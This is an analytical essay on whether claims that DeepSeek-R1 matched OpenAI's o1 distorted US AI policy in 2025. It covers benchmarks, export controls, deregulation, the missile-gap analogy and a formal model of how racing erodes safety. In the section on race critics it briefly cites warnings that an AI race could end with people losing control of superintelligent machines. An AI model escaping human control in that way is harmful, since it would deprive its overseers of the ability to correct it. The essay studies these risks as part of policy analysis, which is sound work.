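# Did Overstated Chinese AI Parity Distort US Strategic Judgment in 2025?

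## DeepSeek's R1 and the American decisions that followed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, on 20 January 2025. It presented R1 as the equal of OpenAI's o1 and charged a small fraction of o1's price. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, and within days the president, his advisers and leading members of Congress were all talking about China's position in AI. Over the next twelve months, the US government changed its rules on selling AI chips to China and tried to remove much of the regulation of AI at home.

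Commentators disagree about how R1 is connected to the American decisions that followed. Some hold that Americans overestimated R1, and that this mistake encouraged talk of a race, weakened safety rules and led Washington to loosen its chip controls. Others reply that R1 corrected an American habit of underrating China, or that the progress was real but people drew the wrong lesson from it. The dispute centres on parity, the claim that Chinese models equal the best American ones. Parity can refer to test scores, usefulness in practice, cost or access to chips, and a model can reach it in one of these and fall well short in another.

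### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model it released in December 2024. During training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its output improves. V3 has 671 billion parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both training and inference need compute, the processing power of specialised chips. R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, so they use a lot of compute at inference as well as in training.

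The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), explains how the model acquired this habit. The researchers gave V3 questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and had it write 16 attempts at each. A simple program marked each attempt right or wrong, then scored it by subtracting the group's average mark and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts were right, each right one scored about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then made the model more likely to write the high-scoring attempts and less likely to write the others. During this training, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, without being shown how to reason. R1-Zero's working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese,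 so the team added thousands of example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek (2025) headed its release note of 20 January with the words "Performance on par with OpenAI-o1". Further down, the same note limits the comparison to "Math, code, and reasoning tasks", and the difference matters. The evidence was a set of benchmarks, fixed collections of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. These are some of the scores that DeepSeek published:

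| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software repairs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
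| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 and o1 are level on mathematics and contest programming, but o1 leads by about 4 points on graduate-level science, 8 on code editing, and 17 on obscure facts. DeepSeek's own figures therefore support parity in benchmark scores only for the kinds of task that R1's training rewarded most directly.

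*DeepSeek-R1* also openly states two reservations about these scores. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so nobody had run both models under the same conditions. The team removed training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but this method misses paraphrases, so the older benchmarks may have leaked into the training data. The peer-reviewed version, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), published in September, also lists practical weaknesses. R1 could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was sensitive to how a user phrased a request.

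There was less evidence on practical use. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers to their own question, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after an adjustment for length and formatting. This result favours R1, but votes on single answers are limited evidence of how well a model handles a day of office work. When R1 was released, the technology news site The Decoder wrote that only real-world use would show whether it matched o1, and noted that OpenAI had already introduced a newer model, o3. In January 2025, o1 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, but it was no longer the best that OpenAI had built.

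Two other features account for much of the attention. R1 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines, and its licence allows commercial use. It was also cheap to use. According to VentureBeat, DeepSeek charged software developers $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $2.19 per million output tokens, about one twenty-seventh of the $15 and $60 that OpenAI charged for o1. These prices are for running the model and are separate from the figure of under $6 million that newspapers soon repeated as the cost of building R1. That figure was an estimate for V3's final training run alone.

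### The week of 27 January

Investors reacted a week after R1's release. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers rely on, lost about 17% of its value, or nearly $600 billion. According to Fortune, this was the largest single-day loss on record for any company. American stocks as a whole lost about $1 trillion. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could match o1 with fewer or weaker chips, the world might need fewer chips.

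Not everyone in the industry accepted that. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, pointed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in February that Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered and that the big developers had not cut their building plans. The fall in the share price reflected investors' fears on one Monday about demand for chips, so it is poor evidence on whether R1 equalled o1.

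The best-remembered reactions to R1 came from outside the AI laboratories. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and an ally of President Trump, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that persuaded many Americans their country had fallen behind. Trump told House Republicans on the Monday that R1 "should be a wake-up call" for American industry. He also called cheaper methods "a positive", since American companies might find the same solution and spend less, but that remark was repeated much less widely.

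Companies responded in their own interest. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 an "impressive model" and said he would bring some releases forward. Nvidia called it an excellent advance and said DeepSeek's technique used chips that complied fully with American export rules. Fortune reported that Meta set up four teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, immediately wrote that R1 showed that the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's rules on AI safety (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). Trump had signed that revocation on the day of R1's release.

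Members of Congress were more certain that they needed to act on DeepSeek than they were about the facts. Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says". John Cornyn, a Republican senator, passed on a suggestion that China might be lying, but also allowed that it might have found a way to use fewer chips and less electricity. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's policies for DeepSeek's progress.

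Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, sounded surer, saying that the release made it "all but official: China is catching up". *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*, by the law firm Mintz, quotes this statement and several others. Catching up is a weaker claim than parity of any kind, and it was probably the more common one that week. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted stronger export controls, the US rules that forbid or license the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Mintz observed that R1 could be used equally well to argue against the controls. Companies that wanted them removed could now argue that DeepSeek had succeeded despite them.

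### American decisions, January 2025 to January 2026

The H20 is an Nvidia chip that the company weakened to comply with American export rules for China. The H200 is a much stronger chip that Nvidia did not design for that market. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, would have capped the number of advanced American chips that most countries could buy, partly to keep the chips from reaching China through third countries. The list below includes Stargate, a private investment plan, because the companies announced it at the White House with the president.

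Official documents give the exact dates of three of these decisions. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Biden's order, and its *Executive Order 14179* (2025) followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced the third decision. The other entries give only the week or month.

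| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| Week of 20 January 2025 | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI Action Plan |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for exports of the H20 to China |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule |
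| July 2025 | The Senate votes to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| July 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that he will allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws |
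| January 2026 | The Commerce Department issues a rule for case-by-case review of H200 exports |

The May entry reads "announces" because the Commerce Department had not yet formally rescinded the AI diffusion rule. Two days before the rule was due to take effect, the department told its officials not to enforce it and left the formal notice and a replacement for later, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

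### Three questions

The charge that overstated parity distorted American judgment contains three separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can assess whether Chinese AI parity was overstated by testing Chinese and American models on the same tasks and estimating the capability lag, the number of months between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model reaching it. The answer may differ depending on whether they compare benchmark scores, practical use, cost or chips.

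**Did officials believe it?** The evidence is what they said and wrote, in public and, where possible, in private. Public statements are hard to interpret because a politician who wants more investment or fewer rules has a reason to emphasize a rival's strength, whatever he believes. Foreign policy scholars call it threat inflation when someone presents a rival as more dangerous or more advanced than the evidence warrants.

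To show that belief in Chinese AI parity changed US decisions, one needs a decision that would have gone differently without it. The order of events rules out some candidates. Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on the day R1 was released, a week before the panic, so his reaction to R1 cannot have caused the revocation. Stargate was announced the same week R1 was released, but CSET cites reports that the project had been in development since at least March 2024. The dates don't settle whether the belief affected decisions from April onwards.

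A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. DeepSeek's admirers may have exaggerated while Warner and others kept their doubts. An official may have believed the claims fully and still have acted for reasons of trade, industry lobbying or a campaign promise. Sacks, for example, used R1 to defend the revocation of the safety rules, a decision Trump had already made. People influenced by R1 could also draw opposite conclusions, since Moolenaar took it as a reason to tighten the chip controls and others took it as a reason to drop them. And if R1 was as good as DeepSeek said, officials could still have drawn a bad policy from an accurate belief.

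## The view that overstated parity distorted US policy

Two groups argue that exaggerated claims about Chinese AI led Washington into bad decisions. Critics of the AI race, who want stronger safety rules and more cooperation with Beijing, say that companies and officials pointed to China's strength to escape regulation at home. Supporters of export controls say that R1's apparent success made the controls look futile. They want to keep the best chips out of China, usually so that the United States can stay ahead.

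### Critics of the AI race

The best-known statement of the critics' case is *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a May 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge. The fiction is that the United States and China are racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China is not running this race. They say that most of its influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, that its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing, they say, has focused on spreading AI through the economy.

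Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would require. The article also reports some contrary evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths towards it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter version of the argument, that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States and that many people who warn about China stand to gain from investment and permissive rules.

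None of this implies that Chinese models were worse than they looked. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that DeepSeek's V3 and an earlier Zhipu model matched the Western frontier in performance, without saying whether they mean test scores or practical use. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a similar claim in *AI's False Gods* (2025), a chapter of its report *Artificial Power*, where it calls R1's capabilities "on par" with those of the leading American models. These critics accuse Americans of misjudging China's aims, which is a separate mistake from overrating its models.

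The critics also describe how American companies use the race as an argument against regulation. *AI Arms Race 2.0*, another chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, traces the practice to the mid-2010s. Opponents of regulation cited the threat of China to argue against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Transformer has more examples. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that America would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. In 2024, a website funded by Marc Andreessen's investment firm warned that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals to the government for the AI Action Plan and invoked it in support of every proposal.

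According to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, Andreessen said that policymakers in Washington tend to favour AI regulation until he brings up China, and then they want American companies to win.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects the three assumptions he says it rests on: that a lead gained through speed will last, that safety rules slow innovation considerably, and that being ahead makes a country safer even without the rules. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its rules for speed would soon lose its lead. On the second, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors, though he acknowledges that much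 of the research comes from environmental regulation. On the third, he argues that deregulation helps adversaries spread disinformation now, would make biological weapons easier to build later, and could eventually lead companies to release AI that nobody can control.

Abiri's first argument is strongest if Chinese parity in benchmark scores is real. If Americans overstated it, the United States had a longer lead than he supposes, and a government might more reasonably have given something up to keep it. A defender of safety rules therefore has to choose between arguing that China is too close for a lead to last and arguing that China is too far behind to justify the alarm.

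By 2026 the critics had broadened their case to the dangers of racing in general. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a rival might win, a race might lead to war, and people might lose control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. They argue that a race would make war more likely by speeding up the automation of military decisions and making the balance of power harder to judge. They want the United States to improve AI safety both alone and with China, which they think has not yet committed to a race but might if provoked.

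By the critics' own chronology, nearly all of the lobbying described above came before January 2025, which limits how much they can blame on R1. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War" on the day after the inauguration, almost a week before the market fell. The AI Now Institute cites Stargate as an example of American firms increasing their commitment after DeepSeek's announcement, but that plan was older than R1.

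Politicians can also talk of a race without believing that China has caught up. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is leading China and will continue to lead. So exaggerated claims of parity at most made an old argument more persuasive for a while.

### Supporters of export controls

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Transformer attributes this policy partly to the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage, and that restricting chips was the best way to slow China down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for tighter controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

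After R1, opponents of the controls could argue that a Chinese company had equalled the best American model with chips that complied with the controls, and that the controls had therefore cost American companies sales without holding China back.

Supporters of chip export controls can dispute the claim that Chinese AI had reached parity with American AI. R1 scored below o1 on several tests in DeepSeek's own results, and the claim of parity in cost was based on the price of a single training run. An official who believed the claims of parity in both performance and cost would conclude that a Chinese company could stay at the frontier with few good chips, and that refusing to sell it more would achieve little.

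Even if DeepSeek matched leading US models, it would not follow that the chip controls failed. To judge whether they worked, we have to compare DeepSeek's results with what it would have achieved if it had been free to buy any chips it could afford. The controls also take time to have an effect, because a company can keep using chips it bought before a rule came into force. A chip shortage also limits how many users DeepSeek can serve after training.

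This is a good defence of the controls, but it doesn't establish that a mistake about parity turned Washington against them. The controls' opponents had other reasons. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips because denying China those chips would encourage it to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If AGI is not close, delaying China by a few years is worth much less, whether or not R1 equalled o1. The industry's commercial objections also predated R1. Oracle, which runs data centres, criticised the planned AI Diffusion Rule on 5 January 2025, two weeks before DeepSeek released the model.

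The two groups also disagree about export controls. The AI Now Institute says that fear of all-powerful AI has contributed to "increasingly aggressive export-control regimes", so it counts the controls among the results of racing. Transformer makes a similar argument, and discloses that its main funder also funded work at CSET and RAND, two institutions that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Self-interest therefore probably doesn't explain its criticism of the controls.

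### Threat inflation and the missile gap

Threat inflation is the exaggeration of a rival's strength or danger, and an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong does not qualify. Showing that it occurred requires evidence that a claim went beyond what people could reasonably have believed at the time, and that someone was promoting the claim.

Habits of thought may also lead people to overrate a rival, even when no one has set out to mislead them. Abiri cites research by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon on hawkish biases, which incline people towards competitive strategies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that talk of a cold war arises largely because officials and pundits treat AI, which has both civilian and military uses, as a matter of national security.

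The standard historical example is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 on a rocket designed as an intercontinental missile. Over the following year, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could build with a great effort, but in public debate they became predictions of what it would build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass production, the US Air Force argued for high estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

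American satellites then photographed the Soviet Union and found very few launch sites. A new estimate in September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers between 10 and 25, and the Soviet Union probably had about four operational missiles. The United States had more, but the Kennedy administration still built a much larger missile force.

The reaction to R1 resembles the reaction to Sputnik. Sputnik showed that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, and R1 showed that DeepSeek could match o1 on competition mathematics. In both cases, many Americans concluded far more than the achievement showed, and some of those who encouraged them had budgets, sales or elections at stake. The American response to the missile gap also outlasted the evidence for the gap, so better measurements of Chinese AI may not change policy quickly.

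The comparison is weaker on the size of the error. The forecasts of 1957 and 1958 were about a hundred times too high, whereas R1 came close to o1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. The Soviet government also hid its missile sites, while anyone could download R1 and test it in the week of its release. But AI capabilities are harder to measure. A few good photographs ended the missile gap, and there is no equivalent for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as analysts count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments are imprecise.

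The policy responses also differ. A government that overrates an enemy usually arms itself and tries to weaken the enemy. Critics of the AI race describe a similar reaction, with companies in place of the armed forces. Supporters of export controls complain instead that Washington overrated China and then became more willing to sell it chips. "Threat inflation" is a poor name for that, because the government would be giving up on holding a rival back.

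### How a mistaken belief could reduce safety

A mathematical version of the critics' argument long predates R1. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

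A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level lower than s − D. It has two options:

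- It can cut its safety to just under s − D and win. It then succeeds with a probability of almost s − D, and that is also the value of this option.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, which the rival values at 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e).

The rival gains by cutting its safety when s − D is greater than s(1 − e). Subtracting s from both sides and rearranging gives s greater than D/e. As long as the leader's safety is above D/e, the rival will undercut it, the leader will have to respond with a cut of its own, and both will work their way down in small steps. They stop when the leader reaches

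s = D/e

because at that point the rival no longer gains enough from winning to justify the extra risk. If D is at least as large as e, the rival would not undercut even a leader that took every precaution, so the leader chooses s = 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result in their report.

With enmity at 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Leader's lead (D) | Safety it chooses (s) | Chance of disaster |
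|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that whatever the teams knew about each other was correct. To represent overstated parity, the model has to be extended to include a leader with a false belief. If the leader is 0.4 ahead but thinks it is only 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 when it could have chosen 0.8, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. The leader gains nothing from this, because the rival would have let it win at 0.8. In this version of the model, the critics are right that a false report of a close race can make people give up safety for no benefit.

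The leader can also make the opposite mistake and lose the race by underrating its rival. If it is 0.1 ahead but thinks it is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A rival that knows the truth can then cut its own safety to just under 0.7 and win, with a 30% chance of disaster. Whether this is worse than overrating the rival, which makes the leader less safe, depends on how much one minds the rival winning.

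The main finding of *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, is that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams with enmity at 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster if the teams know neither capability, about 56% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. This complicates the critics' argument, because accurate information about Chinese models would not always make a race safer. It would help if it revealed a wide American lead, but could do harm if it revealed a narrow one.

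### Objections to the model

Companies such as OpenAI, rather than governments, make most decisions about how much safety testing to do before a release, although Washington can set rules that influence them. Each company has several competitors, and in the model the leader responds only to the team in second place. In the week of R1's release, a Google model was level with o1 on Chatbot Arena, so OpenAI had a close American rival. If the companies behaved as the model assumes, they would have cut back on safety even if DeepSeek had never existed. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own view that the real race is between American companies strengthens this objection.

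Nobody has measured the parameters either. There is no agreed way to convert a capability lag in months into a value of D, and no scale for the enmity between two governments. The numbers in the table therefore show the direction of an effect, but not how much safety anyone gave up in 2025. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to treat the numbers in their own, simpler model only as a ranking of outcomes. That model describes the position they oppose, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They reply that racing also makes the other country more likely to race, so a government that counts only its own gain in speed will overestimate the benefit.

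The trade-off at the centre of the model is real, and some officials have stated it openly. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. His statement shows that he was willing to trade safety for speed, but not that he was mistaken about China's position.

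*Racing to the precipice* assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later relaxed this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by varying how much a small lead in performance affects the chance of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Information about rivals can then raise or lower the risk, because states that learn they are close have more reason to cut safety, while states that learn they are far apart compete less. A false report of parity would do the most harm where the true gap was wide enough that knowing about it would have led both sides to compete less.

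The strength and hostility of the lagging state also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state holds back from a risky technology until it has caught up. The leader then has little reason to hurry. If it wrongly believes its rival is very capable, it may prepare for a danger that does not exist.

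*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that use new AI systems internally before releasing them. The firms can agree to slow down, but each can observe the other's progress only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking the agreement more attractive. The same delay makes parity difficult to judge from outside. In January 2025 people compared R1 with o1, the product they could use, but a company's best unreleased system may be well ahead of the one it sells.

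All of these models assume that competitors respond to each other's position, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people do. Participants in a simplified race chose between Safe development and Unsafe development, which was faster. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead, and players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a leader takes risks because a rival is close. The experiment is therefore more relevant to Americans who thought their country had already fallen behind than to those who, like Chuck Schumer, said China was catching up.

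The critics also claim that talk of a race with China makes people less willing to support safety rules. The experiment measured how people behave in a game, so a survey experiment would test this claim more closely. Researchers would describe AI as a race with China to only some respondents, then ask all of them about the same rules.

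## The view that DeepSeek corrected American complacency

Some people welcomed the alarm over R1 because they thought Americans had been underestimating Chinese AI. On this view, officials, executives and investors believed that Chinese models were years behind, and within a week of R1 they learned that the gap was only months. A government that thinks it is years ahead has little reason to act quickly against chip smuggling, or to care whose free models the world's programmers build on. Some people then went too far and talked of parity, but American judgment may still have been better in February 2025 than in December 2024.

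### Sacks and those who agreed with him

David Sacks made this argument repeatedly. On 28 January 2025, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, he called R1 "basically comparable in capabilities" to o1, which he said had come out about four months earlier, and he put the American lead at three to six months. He said American companies had become a little complacent because they didn't realise how close the Chinese companies were. In June he told Bloomberg Television that before DeepSeek, people had thought Chinese models were years behind, "and we realized that they are only months behind", according to The Japan Times. He repeated the three-to-six-month estimate that month, and the White House clarified that he was talking about models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

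Sacks was therefore claiming a short capability lag, not parity. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published by the security company Recorded Future in May 2025, gave the same range. Sacks also used the close race to argue against regulation and Biden's chip rules, but that does not make his estimate wrong.

Senate leaders of both parties agreed that Congress had needed a jolt. *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*, from the R Street Institute, quotes John Thune, the Republican majority leader, calling R1 "a wake-up call for us". Chuck Schumer called it a wake-up call that Congress "desperately needs", in remarks quoted by Mintz. A day earlier, he had told the Senate that such competition was precisely why he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress (Schumer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). Schumer therefore thought Congress had been slow, but he did not include himself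 among those who had failed to anticipate Chinese competition.

Several analysts made a similar case. Adam Thierer (2025), who opposes much AI regulation, told a House committee that R1 had shocked markets and policy circles "and rightly so". He pointed out that only days later Alibaba had announced a model that outperformed R1, which suggested that DeepSeek was not an exception. Steidler, in *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*, credited Trump with adding "a dose of much-needed reality" to how policymakers saw AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) was more guarded. He thought that America's AI industry arguably needed shaking up, but that R1's success raised difficult questions.

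Yasir Atalan, a data fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, made the most careful version of this argument in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. He argued that the gap was narrower than people had assumed and that Chinese laboratories were finding ways to produce powerful models with less computing power. But he rejected the comparison with Sputnik, because the Soviet satellite owed little to American expertise, whereas DeepSeek depended on American chips and drew on American research. His argument requires only that the gap was smaller than Washington expected, so it holds even if R1 was clearly worse than o1.

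### Estimates made before R1

Sacks was right that well-informed people had spoken of a gap of years. In June 2023, the policy researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs, that China trailed "years, not months" behind in large language models. They relied partly on conversations with Chinese researchers, and also examined two Chinese systems that had attracted a lot of attention. WuDao 2.0 had ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined the predictions of several models, which inflated the count. Baidu launched its Ernie Bot with only prerecorded examples, and early users found that it struggled with basic mathematics and translation.

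Business leaders gave similar estimates the following year. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave his in an interview reported by TechNode (2024). After attending an AI conference in Shanghai, a writer for Fortune (2024) agreed with Tsai, partly because the Chinese-language internet offers developers less text to train on. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told TIME after a visit to China that the US was two to three years ahead, an estimate that Analytics India Magazine had put in a headline by May 2024 (*US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI*). Nover reported pessimism in China too, where researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had warned the premier that the country was falling far behind and relied on Meta's open models.

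Other people had already concluded that the gap was smaller. In November 2023, L-Squared, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and Zhang, an editor there, gave chatbots ten prompts covering five kinds of office work. *Putting China's Top LLMs to the Test* reported that Kimi, made by the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4 at brainstorming, summarising, writing in Chinese and finding information online. GPT-4 was better at editing English and more willing to answer political questions. L-Squared and Zhang admitted that their method was "far from rigorous", but the results were evidence about practical use and led them to doubt that Chinese models were years behind.

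Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a Pentagon symposium in February 2024 that the United States should treat China as having caught up, though he added that the best models were still American. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the Pentagon had just hired his company to test AI models. That August, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024). The report used SuperCLUE, a benchmark of Chinese-language ability, on which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 6 points in April 2024 and 4 points in June. DeepSeek's V2 model was already near the top of the June ranking, one point behind Alibaba's.

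Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google China and now heads the AI company 01.AI, gave the most precise figures for the gap between Chinese and American models. NBC Chicago reported his first figure in September. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reports that he gave a shorter one in October while launching his own model, so he had a commercial interest in a small gap.

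| Date | Who | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner and colleagues | At least two or three years behind |
| November 2023 | L-Squared and Zhang | Best chatbot near GPT-4 for office work |
| February 2024 | Alexandr Wang | "Very meaningfully caught up" |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai | Probably two years behind |
| By May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Two to three years behind |
| July 2024 | Fortune | At least two years behind |
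| August 2024 | ITIF | Behind, but closing quickly |
| September 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Top models six to nine months behind, weaker ones about 15 |
| October 2024 | Kai-Fu Lee | Top models five months behind |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | Ahead of the United States |

Schmidt changed his mind two months before R1. He told Bloomberg he had been convinced China was two to two and a half years behind, but new models such as Alibaba's Qwen had proved him wrong, according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. At Harvard that month he went further and said the United States was falling behind. He cited Chinese subsidies, plentiful electricity, and the failure of American export controls to keep enough chips out of Chinese hands, according to Mao and Patel (2024) in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*.

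### How the estimates compare with later measurements

The research institute Epoch AI later measured the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day, the institute takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher. Epoch AI finds that this lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023 and averaged 7 months. The 14-month lag occurred in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

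Tsai and Schmidt spoke when the measured lag was close to its widest, but two years was still about ten months too long. Fortune's writer was off by at least ten months. The estimate by Toner and colleagues is harder to check, because the ECI data begin in January 2023 and cannot show a lag of two or three years that June. But a Chinese model passed GPT-4 eleven months after their article appeared. China took 14 months to match the best American model of that summer, which is longer than "months" suggests but much shorter than Toner and colleagues implied.

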